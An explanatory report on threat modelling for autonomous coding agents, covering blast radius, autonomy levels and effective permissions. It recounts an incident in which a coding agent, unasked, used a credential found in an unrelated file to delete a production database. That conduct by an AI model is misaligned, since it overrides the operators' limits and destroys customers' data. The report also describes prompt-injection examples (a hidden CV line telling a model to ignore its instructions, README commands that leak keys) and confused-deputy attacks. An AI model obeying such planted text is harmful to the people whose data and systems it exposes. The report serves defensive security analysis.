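# Threat modelling for autonomous coding agents: how blast radius grows with agent autonomy

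## What coding agents are and what a threat model contains

A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit code and execute commands. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Earlier tools only suggested how to finish the line a developer was typing, and nothing happened until the developer accepted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Newcastle University, traces the change from these tools to assistants that wrote whole functions, and then to agents that plan a task, run commands and submit the finished work. Cloud coding agents do this on a remote machine, often with nobody watching, and return the result for review.

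Threat modelling, which predates coding agents, is the practice of writing down what in a system needs protection, how harm could reach it and what defences exist. People who apply it to coding agents have argued that an agent's blast radius, the most damage a failure could do given everything the agent can reach, grows with its permissions, its tools and the time it works unsupervised. The strong form of this argument is about what an agent could do, while a weaker form is about what agents in use actually do, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

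A hypothetical company runs a payments service. Its code is in one repository, a shared store that keeps every version of every file. Whenever the code changes, a set of automated jobs called continuous integration (CI) builds the service and runs its tests. The company has a staging database, where engineers test changes, and a production database, which holds real customers' records. When one test starts to fail, an engineer opens an issue (an entry in the project's task list) with the request "repair the failing test" and assigns it to a coding agent.

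### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a test itself. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, carries out its tool calls and enforces its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex. For the payments task, it would run roughly as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any instruction file for the project, and the task.
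2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite".
3. The harness executes the tool call, provided its rules allow it.
4. The harness appends the output (here, the error that the failing test prints) to the context and sends the whole to the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user request.

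The model keeps no memory of earlier steps, so the harness has to store the context and resend it at each step. Every file the agent opens and every error message it triggers can therefore influence its later actions.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a working agent built for teaching and research, whose entire loop takes 18 lines of code. Codex and OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, have the same control structure as Ark but different tools. Ark's five tools let it list files, read them, search them, run one fixed test command, and finish by proposing a change, which takes effect only if the user approves. Codex has more than twenty tools, including a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. If Ark had a shell, the same 18 lines could do whatever the user account they run under permits.

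Valente also tried Ark on ten small maintenance tasks, three of them bug fixes that began, like the payments task, with a failing test. Ark solved eight, averaging about seven tool calls and 23 seconds per task. In six of the ten runs it listed the files, read some, proposed a change, applied it and ran the tests, in that order. In one of the two failures, Ark's repair passed every test available to it but mishandled a case that only the hidden tests covered, which matters to anyone who plans to judge an agent by its test results. Ten tasks, each run once with one model, are too few to measure how often this happens, but the failure involved no attacker and no unusual permission.

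### Instructions and data in one stream

The context mixes text from very different sources, such as the maker's standing rules, the user's request, a file that a stranger wrote, and a web page. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, with "system" at the top, then "developer", "user" and "assistant". But the model receives these roles only as markers in a single sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that, in agents generally, only such markers distinguish system instructions from tool outputs, and the model processes both through the same mechanism.

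Prompt injection exploits this with text that an agent reads as material for its task but obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has commanded a system they never had access to. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker only writes something that the system will later process.

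Older technology had similar problems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a comparable flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. The fix was a way of writing queries that guarantees the database will never treat a visitor's input as a command.

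David C argues that such a cure cannot be applied to language models. Engineers can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database, but a language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to treat it as a risk that remains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) is a little less pessimistic. It treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, with the caveat "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that training models to give trusted instructions priority reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers have tested the method mainly on models outside deployed agents.

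Filtering is harder in software projects than in CVs because, as Jha and colleagues point out, a repository is full of legitimate instructions. A README file (the introductory note in most projects) may tell the reader which command installs the software, and an agent that refused to act on it would be of little use. Issues, code comments, package descriptions and error messages reach the agent by the same route. So a filter cannot discard everything that looks like an instruction, which in the payments case would include the issue that sets the task. It would have to pick out the instructions the user would want the agent to follow.

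### What surrounds the agent

If no one can guarantee which instructions the model will obey, much depends on what the harness and surrounding systems allow it to do.

A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove it may use a service. The service generally checks the credential but not why the program is using it, so an agent that holds one can use it for something other than its task.

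A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Egress control is the part of the sandbox that limits where the program can send data. It would not stop an agent from reading a secret file, but it would stop the agent from sending the contents to most outside addresses. Approval prompts ask a person to allow an action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

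A connector links the agent to an outside service such as an issue tracker, a chat system or a database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, which standardizes how tools are described and called. A company can write an MCP server (the program on the tool's side of the link) once and use it with any compatible agent. However, the agent's sandbox may not cover the server's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

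CI jobs run the code in the repository, including code that an agent has just changed. They often have access to secrets so that they can fetch private components or release the software.

### The parts of a threat model

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, sets out four questions in its *Threat Modeling Project*: what the system is, what can go wrong, what its owners will do about that, and whether they have done enough. Most methods of threat modelling work through some or all of these questions. The answers have a fairly standard set of parts, which are easiest to see in the example of a house. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses that example.

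The assets are the valuables in the house, such as jewellery, passports and photographs. The sources of harm include burglars, but the guide also names roommates and guests. Entry points are the places where someone could reach the assets, such as doors and windows. A trust boundary is a point where authority or goods pass between parties the owner trusts to different degrees, such as the front door or, in a shared house, each bedroom door. Controls are protective measures such as locks, alarms and safes. The remaining risk is the risk that the controls don't remove. For example, insurance will replace a stolen laptop but not the only copy of a family photograph.

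Writing down the parts of a threat model separately exposes mismatches between them. A better lock on the front door won't stop a dishonest roommate, who is already past that boundary, but a safe might. A coding agent that runs inside a company's systems with the company's credentials is also already past the boundary, whatever its intentions.

The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by the security group of W3C, the web standards body, adds assumptions to the list. The householder may assume that the neighbour with the spare key is honest, and the guide advises asking what threat appears if such an assumption fails. It sorts the possible responses to a threat into four types: eliminating it, reducing it, transferring it to someone else (as insurance does), or accepting it.

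The W3C guide also separates threat modelling from risk scoring. A threat model records what could happen, and any estimate of how likely that is comes afterwards. EFF gives the example of a building collapse, which is a threat in both San Francisco and Stockholm but a far greater risk in San Francisco, where earthquakes are common. A threat model for a coding agent can therefore establish what the agent could do without estimating how likely it is to do it.

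Two parts of a threat model need some adapting to fit coding agents: the source of harm and the trust boundary. The source of harm need not be an attacker. Jha and colleagues' class of "compromised agents" includes both agents that an attacker has manipulated and agents whose own judgement is unreliable, and the difference matters little to someone whose database has been deleted. Coding agents also have many trust boundaries. The survey lists five, which lie between the person and the agent, the agent and the model, the agent and its tools, the local machine and the cloud, and the agent and the wider world of packages and plug-ins. One task may cross all of them, and false information accepted at one boundary tends to be trusted at the next. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan, security specialists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, advise companies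 to include these assistants explicitly in their threat models, since developers already work with elevated privileges and an assistant can inherit them.

### Six levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does before a person must approve or review its work. Jha and colleagues divide autonomy into six levels, modelled partly on those used for self-driving cars. In the table, a diff is a line-by-line display of a proposed change, and a pull request is a change submitted to a shared repository for review.

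| Level | What the agent does | What the human still approves | How far the agent reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Each suggestion, before it enters the file | The line in progress |
| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy a fragment into the project | The fragment the developer adopts |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the repository and proposes edits to several files | Each set of changes, shown as a diff | The repository, after acceptance |
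| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, calls outside tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising | The developer's machine, the build server, connected services |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits work without approval of each step | The finished result, such as a pull request or a deployed application | Shared infrastructure and production |
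| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement tasks unprompted | The governing policies, and exceptions to them | Whatever the policy allows |

The paper singles out two of the steps. At L3 the agent begins to execute actions instead of proposing them, so a flaw can affect a real machine. At L4 the person stops approving individual actions and reviews the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work.

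A level describes how an agent is used, so the same product can run at different levels. In the survey's example, a single coding agent operates at L2 when a developer approves each change and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. The Codex documentation also describes settings that allow different degrees of autonomy. One makes Codex ask before it edits a file or runs a command. Another lets it edit and run commands freely within the project folder, and a third, which OpenAI advises against, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. A security team that knows only that developers use Codex therefore knows very little about the level at which it runs.

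A weakness of the scale is that each level combines how much the human approves with how far the agent reaches, although the two can vary independently. OpenAI's documentation lists a configuration for CI jobs in which Codex never asks for approval and can only read files. By the approval column, that agent belongs at L4 or above, yet it cannot change any code. Conversely, an engineer might approve every command of an agent that has the password to the production database. Even if the payments company knows that its agent runs at L4, it still has to find out what the agent can access.

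## What blast radius means and why it is said to grow with autonomy

Stated more exactly, an agent's blast radius is the worst outcome over all the sequences of actions open to it. In symbols, let S be the set of action sequences the agent can complete before someone stops it, and let D(s) be the damage that a sequence s would do. The blast radius B is then

B = max D(s), taken over every s in S.

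Nobody can list every sequence of actions that an agent with a shell could take, so a security team thinks of a few very bad ones, such as deleting the production database, and uses the worst as its estimate of the blast radius. The estimate will be too low if the team has overlooked something worse.

### What the measure leaves out

The formula contains no probabilities, so two agents with the same access and supervision have the same blast radius, even if one has worked for a year without a mistake and the other failed yesterday. A team has to estimate the probability of failure separately. Expected loss is the average damage across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Realised damage is the damage a failure actually caused, which is at most the blast radius and usually far less.

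Blast radius is also different from attack surface, the set of points through which an outsider could influence the agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries warn that every component of an agent system widens its attack surface. An agent that browses the open web but can write to only one text file has a large attack surface and a tiny blast radius. An agent that holds the production password has a large blast radius even if it reads only its own engineers' instructions, which keeps its attack surface small.

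Model capability is harder to separate. An agent's permissions may allow a sequence of actions that its model isn't capable of devising. The sequence still counts towards blast radius under the definition above, because an attacker could supply the missing steps or the company could switch to a better model. Anthropic's May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products* uses the term more loosely and counts a model's capability among the things that enlarge its blast radius.

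### Counting the damage

The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is part of blast radius, but likelihood is not. An engineer can restore a file that an agent deleted in seconds if the repository had already saved it, but no one can take back customер records that the agent sent to a stranger. Between these extremes, much of the harm depends on how long the repair takes and what stops working in the meantime.

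For the payments company with the failing test, the calculation might run as follows, using invented costs. In this example, the agent has no internet access and cannot reach the backups, and a person reviews its code before anyone uses it.

| What the agent can reach | Worst outcome the team has thought of | Time to restore | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private copy of the repository | The agent ruins the copy | 1 hour | $100 |
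| The copy and the staging database | It also wipes the staging database | 8 hours | $9,700 |
| The copy, the staging database and the production database | It also deletes the production records | 12 hours | $405,700 |

An engineer's time costs $100 an hour, and replacing the private copy takes one hour ($100). If the agent wipes the staging database, two engineers need eight hours to rebuild it ($1,600), and ten colleagues who rely on it lose a day's work ($8,000). If it deletes the production records, the service is down for 12 hours at $20,000 an hour ($240,000). Five engineers work throughout the outage ($6,000), and staff then have to reconstruct the payments made since the last backup ($150,000).

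The last figure depends on more than the agent's permissions. If the company could restore the production database in two hours instead of 12, the total would fall to $200,700, with the agent's access unchanged. If the agent could also send data to the internet, the total would include the cost of exposing customers' records, which backups don't reduce. The team may also have missed a more expensive failure. An agent that quietly altered a few balances each day, until the backups contained the same errors, might cost the company more than one that deleted everything at once.

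Suppose the company grants all three kinds of access and the agent completes 10,000 tasks. In 9,990 of them it does no harm. In nine it makes a mistake that costs $500 to repair, and in one it does the full $405,700 of damage. The average loss is about $41 per task. Multiplying the overall failure rate (ten in 10,000) by the blast radius would give about $406, about ten times too much, because most failures do far less damage than the worst case. The blast radius can therefore put a ceiling on expected loss, but estimating that loss also requires data on what failures usually cost.

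### When failures become rarer and larger

In its May 2026 article, Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that safeguards and model training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the "theoretical blast radius" only grows as capabilities and access expand. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, but it now grants that access routinely.

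Whether the overall risk goes up or down depends on which component changes more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks and that each such failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per task. Better training then makes serious failures ten times rarer, one in 10,000, and the company responds by giving the agent access that makes each of them a hundred times as costly, $1,000,000. The expected loss is now $100 per task. It has risen tenfold, although the agent has become ten times more reliable:

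(1/10) × 100 = 10.

To keep the expected loss where it was, the company would have needed failures to become a hundred times rarer.

The example treats likelihood and damage as independent, but they often aren't. Connecting an agent to an email system, for instance, gives it more to damage and gives strangers a way to send it instructions, so both can rise together. The number of failures also depends on the number of tasks. A company that halves its agent's failure rate but gives it four times as much work should expect twice as many failures.

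An average can also hide a loss that an organisation could not survive. A company with $500,000 in the bank could afford an expected loss of $100 per task but would not survive the one failure that costs $1,000,000. It has reason to limit the blast radius however rare that failure is.

### The argument in four premises

Few of the people who say that blast radius grows with autonomy set out the steps. The argument can be put in four premises.

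1. A failure can do no more damage than the agent's effective permissions allow.
2. Adding a permission or a tool never shrinks the set of things the agent can reach.
3. The longer the agent runs unchecked, the more of that set it can reach before someone stops it.
4. In practice, people give an agent more autonomy by granting it more permissions, more tools and more unsupervised time.

Effective permissions are everything the agent can do, including through credentials it finds and systems it can trigger. This broad definition makes the first premise true almost by stipulation, but the premise would be false if permissions meant only those an administrator might list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, gives the example of a developer's assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that hosts repositories.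 When the assistant hands over a task, the token leaks to a second agent whose assigned permissions allow very little. An attacker who sends the second agent the right request can then have it delete a private repository or make the repository public.

The second premise covers additions but not replacements. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from its list of security risks for language model applications, describes an application that needs to write output to a file. A developer could give it a shell, which can also run any other command, or a tool that only writes the file. Replacing the shell with the narrow tool reduces the blast radius, but adding the narrow tool while keeping the shell does not. Adding an "undo" tool does not reduce the worst case either, because in the worst sequence of actions the agent never uses it.

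A longer run cannot reduce what an agent is able to do, because anything it can do in ten steps it can also do in the first ten steps of a hundred. OWASP recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given period, because this gives people more opportunity to notice a problem before the damage is serious. Suppose a faulty agent issues $50 refunds and the payment system allows ten an hour. The company loses $1,500 if someone notices after three hours, and $12,000 if no one notices for a day.

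If nothing else changes, giving an agent more permissions, tools or unsupervised time never lowers the upper bound on damage. This follows from the first three premises, because each increase keeps every sequence already in S and may add others, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The word "grows" is therefore fair, as long as it can include staying the same.

Blast radius grows unevenly with autonomy, not in proportion to it. In the payments example the agent gains one database at a time, but the staging database multiplies the blast radius by 97 and the production database multiplies it by about 42. A second password for the same staging database would add nothing. The effect of time is just as uneven. The loss from refunds rises hour by hour until the account is empty, whereas a deletion can take a single command, after which another month of unsupervised work makes little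 difference. A security team will therefore learn little about the blast radius by counting permissions or hours, and needs to find the few permissions that account for most of it.

These arguments concern the maximum damage an agent could do, and they do not establish that actual damage grows. An agent may never use a permission it holds. Extra access could even reduce damage, for example if an agent that can query the staging database catches its mistakes there before they reach customers. Researchers need records of both incidents and ordinary use to find out what happens on balance.

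This claim is close to a definition, but it is useful in practice because it holds whatever goes wrong. OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets an application take damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The payments company can work out that its agent cannot delete the production records without the production password, whether the agent misreads the task or obeys a stranger's hidden instruction.

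### A sealed machine and a production key

The fourth premise is a claim about how people use agents, and it can be false. An agent could work for a month on a sealed machine with a private copy of the repository, no credentials and no network connection, and nobody checking on it until the month is over. Few agents in use today have as much autonomy, but if the seal holds, the worst it could do is ruin the copy and waste a month of computing time.

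Harm could still come later if someone put the finished code into production without reading it. The agent's work would then have reached the production system through a person, and the company would have to count that route in the blast radius. If someone reviews the code properly, a month of unsupervised work in the sealed machine puts less at risk than a minute of work with the access agents have in many offices.

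The opposite case is an agent that holds the production password but needs approval for every command. An engineer asks it to delete some old test records and approves its one command after a quick look. The command names the wrong database and deletes the customers' records. Sotiropoulos lists a broadly similar real incident, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database with a command. That agent was working autonomously, but the deletion did not depend on a long run.

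Products on the market already separate autonomy from reach. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container for Claude Code, an isolated environment where the agent can work unattended without asking for approval of each action. The company reasons that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight. Such a container increases autonomy by reducing what the agent can reach, which is the reverse of what the fourth premise describes.

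Jha and colleagues' threat model has three dimensions: information, which is everything that influences the agent's reasoning; operational authority, which is what the agent may do; and autonomy, which is how far people delegate decisions to it. The sealed agent has high autonomy and very little authority, while the agent with the production key has low autonomy and a lot of authority. Authority limits how much damage the agent can do. Autonomy affects how close to that limit a failure can get before someone intervenes, and information affects how likely the agent is to act harmfully.

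The fourth premise is still a reasonable description of many deployments. Jha and colleagues observe that current coding agents often need write access to repositories, permission to run commands and install packages, and a connection to CI. Some deployments add access to cloud infrastructure and production services. Anthropic's account of what it now allows Claude to do internally is consistent with this. If this pattern is typical, autonomy and blast radius will tend to rise together. But the link comes from decisions about access, which a company can make differently.

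### Who makes the argument, and in what form

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this claim. It argues that risks to people increase with the control a user gives up to a system. The researchers, from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, describe five levels of agent, ranging from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to those in which the model writes and executes new code. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each value.

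Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to safety, privacy and security all rise with autonomy. Autonomy also brings benefits. For instance, agents become more useful assistants, and accurate ones can save people more time. The researchers find no clear benefit in full autonomy, however, and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people retain some control. Some people want full autonomy because they expect it to help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error, or because they think artificial general intelligence would require it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence.

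The researchers support this argument with examples and concepts, not with measurements of harm at different levels of autonomy. Some of their examples concern authority more than autonomy. For instance, they point out that an agent connected to its user's bank account to make purchases could drain the account. This danger comes from the agent's access to the account, because an agent without access could not take money from it even if it made all its decisions alone.

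The paper also defines full autonomy in two ways that differ for coding agents. In its table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if its model creates and executes new code, which would include nearly every coding agent with a shell, even one in a sealed machine. Elsewhere the paper defines fully autonomous systems as those that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Depending on the definition, the paper opposes either a product category that many developers already use or only running such products without limits. Its security reasoning fits the narrower reading better. It notes that at lower levels developers can limit a breach by blocking communication with third parties, and a sandbox with egress control gives the developers of a coding agent much the same power.

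OWASP's entry on excessive agency separates three root causes of risk: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a person's email through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker emails the person hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could have prevented this with any one of three measures: choosing an extension that only reads mail, signing in to the mail service with read-only permission, or making the user review each message and press "send". If the first two are in place, the assistant can safely work without anyone approving its messages, because it cannot send any.

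In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but that agents called for a deeper treatment. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the new framework introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent receives only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The name echoes least privilege, the older rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Applying least privilege would take the production password away from the payments agent, and applying least agency would also mean checking whether the agent needs to decide for itself which tests to rewrite.

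Excessive agency has also moved up OWASP's list for language-model applications, from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The ranking reflects how serious the list's contributors think the problem is and does not measure how much damage it has caused.

Governments have adopted a cautious version of this argument. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance stating that the privileges assigned to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce" and that autonomy amplifies the effects of design flaws, misconfiguration and incomplete oversight. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

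In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle purchasing, and checks the permissions only on the first day. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. The scenario shows how such harm could happen, but not how often it does. The agent's privileges determine how bad the outcome could be, but the level of risk also depends on how likely an attacker is to get in.

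The agencies recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation starts with a restricted agent and expands its access and independence as experience accumulates. Raising the two together is simple to administer, but it builds the fourth premise into policy. The payments company could let its agent work on the private copy for increasingly long periods without giving it another password. In a July 2026 follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats autonomy as something to limit separately from access. It calls for explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, a way to halt agents, and the ability to reverse their actions where necessary.

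### The cost of not deploying

The usual reply to these warnings is that not using agents also has a downside. Anthropic argues that once agents can do work that used to require a person or a team, companies that don't deploy them give up so much that the balance tips heavily towards adoption, as long as the products can be made safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it reports that the extra access makes its developers more productive, but its article doesn't say by how much. Still, the argument is sound in principle. If an agent saves the payments company two hours of an engineer's time, worth $200, an expected loss of $41 does not look like a good reason not to use it.

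This comparison leaves out the option of giving the agent only some of the access in the table. To repair the failing test, the agent may need only the private copy of the repository. In that case, the company would still save its $200, and the worst outcome would cost $100 instead of $405,700. The production password accounts for almost all of the blast radius and doesn't help with this task. The cost of not deploying is a reason to grant the access that the work requires, but not the rest.

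Some tasks require more access. If a fault appears only in the production system, an agent without access to that system may be unable to find it. A company could then let the agent read the production database but not change it, and Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access can be deployed far more broadly than one that can write to production. Customers' records could still leak, so the company would also need to control where the agent can send data. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. Anthropic says its most confined product, which runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's own servers, has a minimal blast radius but an equally low limit on what Claude can do there.

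Anthropic and the six agencies agree more here than their tone suggests. Anthropic refers its readers to the agencies' guidance, and both want hard limits on what an agent can reach. They differ on how much usefulness to give up for safety. The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest that it might be better to simplify or abolish some repetitive work than to hand it to an agent. Anthropic is already giving agents access and looking for ways to limit the damage they can do.

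## The permissions an agent holds

The first premise of the argument is that a failure can do no more damage than the agent's effective permissions allow. This helps a security team only if the team can work out what those permissions are. Nominal permissions are the ones somebody deliberately granted for the agent's work, and they are the ones an administrator would list. Effective permissions also include whatever the agent can do with credentials it finds and systems it can trigger. Used permissions are those the agent has exercised.

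Used permissions always fall within the effective ones, but they can fall outside the nominal ones. For example, an agent that finds a password and logs in with it has used a permission nobody gave it. A log of past activity can therefore prove that the nominal list is incomplete, but a log with no such logins doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the agent may not have opened the file containing the password yet.

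### Following the credentials

To find the effective permissions, a team starts with the nominal ones and follows each credential to whatever it opens.

1. List every system the agent can reach and what it can do there.
2. Search those systems for credentials the agent could read, and for jobs it could start that run with other permissions.
3. For each credential, check with the service that issued it what it allows, and whether the agent's machine can connect to that service. Add anything new to the list.
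4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new entries until a round adds nothing.

In symbols, let P₀ be the nominal permissions and let F(P) be everything that a holder of the permissions P can obtain in one step. Then

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∪ F(Pₖ).

A company has a finite number of systems, so the set eventually stops growing. This final set is the agent's effective permissions.

Suppose the payments company gives its agent a private copy of the repository and the password to the staging database. An engineer who searches the staging database finds a settings table containing another password, which a nightly job uses to copy sample records out of the production database. The account that uses this password can also delete production records, so the first round adds the production database. The production database contains no further credentials, so the second round adds nothing. With the invented costs used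 earlier, the worst outcome rises from $9,700 on the nominal list to $405,700 on the effective list.

The third step is easy to skip because people tend to assume that a credential allows only what they created it for. The engineer who set up the nightly job probably thought of its password as only for copying.

### Authority that comes with the machine

Some of an agent's power is ambient authority, which comes from where the agent runs rather than from anyone granting it for the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how this authority spreads through cloud-hosted agents. It models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, an environment and the authority available in that environment. The model chooses a tool, the tool runs in the environment, and any command it runs automatically receives the environment's credentials, without anyone deciding whether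 that command should have them.

In Goel's first scenario, a coding agent works in a container where the access keys are stored as environment variables, settings that every program in the container can read. An attacker writes a README file that recommends commands for analysing the code. The agent runs the commands, which send the keys to the attacker even though all the software involved works as intended.

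An agent can also use permissions it doesn't hold by starting a process that has them. Goel calls CI pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms, since an agent confined to a container may be able to trigger a job that runs with production credentials. A list of the agent's nominal permissions would not include this production access.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. In another of Goel's scenarios, the confused deputy is an agent that a company runs for all its developers, with an account that can read all the company's source code. A developer who has no access to a certain repository asks the agent what is in it, and the agent fetches the contents. The repository's access check passes because the agent is allowed to read the code, but nothing checks whether the developer is. An attacker who takes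 over that developer's account can get the code the same way. Prompt injection also makes an agent a confused deputy, but the request comes from whoever wrote the text the agent is reading.

In a small experiment, Goel also gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell and a tool for web requests, and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios, first without a defence and then with one. When the environment contained secrets, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, it exposed none and still completed its task every time. In a different scenario, he left the agent's authority unchanged and filtered the text it read for injected instructions. The agent followed such instructions in nine of ten runs without the filter and in five of ten with it.

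The first result was almost guaranteed, because an agent cannot leak a secret that isn't there. The experiment also showed that the agent didn't need the secrets for its task, though Goel designed the task himself. He acknowledges that he hasn't tested deployments where legitimate work requires broad authority.

### The PocketOS deletion

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, when he still believed that most of the recent data was lost. The hosting provider, Railway, gave its own account after the data was recovered, in Abdelwahab's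 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. It looked for an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains for its services. The agent used it to send a single command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place.

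Crane's most recent restorable backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts differ on where the agent was working. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes an agent that PocketOS used "against live infrastructure" instead of keeping it in a test environment, while Crane says the task was in staging. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if nominal permissions are distinguished from effective ones. The agent was assigned to work in staging, but it could reach production from there.

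Reports also differ on how much data survived, mostly because some of them predate the recovery. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. He says Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, even those who have not set up their own. The agent's command had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

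The founder and the provider disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Customers could create a token for the whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Crane does seem to be right about operations, because none of the three kinds of token restricts its holder to one type of action, such as changing domains.

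Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's explanation is predicted text like the rest of its output, and Crane's question invited an admission of guilt. Both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the command, so it is better established.

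### What would have reduced the damage

Neither side has published a financial cost, but PocketOS had about three days of disruption, from Friday to Monday. It lost no data permanently if Railway's account of the recovery is right. Without the recovery, it would have lost three months of reservations.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. At worst, the agent could have disconnected the company's services from their web addresses, which staff could have reversed. Railway's narrower tokens might not have helped as much. Custom domains normally belong to live services, so a token for managing them probably had to cover the production environment, and could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Limiting the token to one project would have reduced the blast radius by protecting everything else in the account, but the actual damage could have been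 the same.

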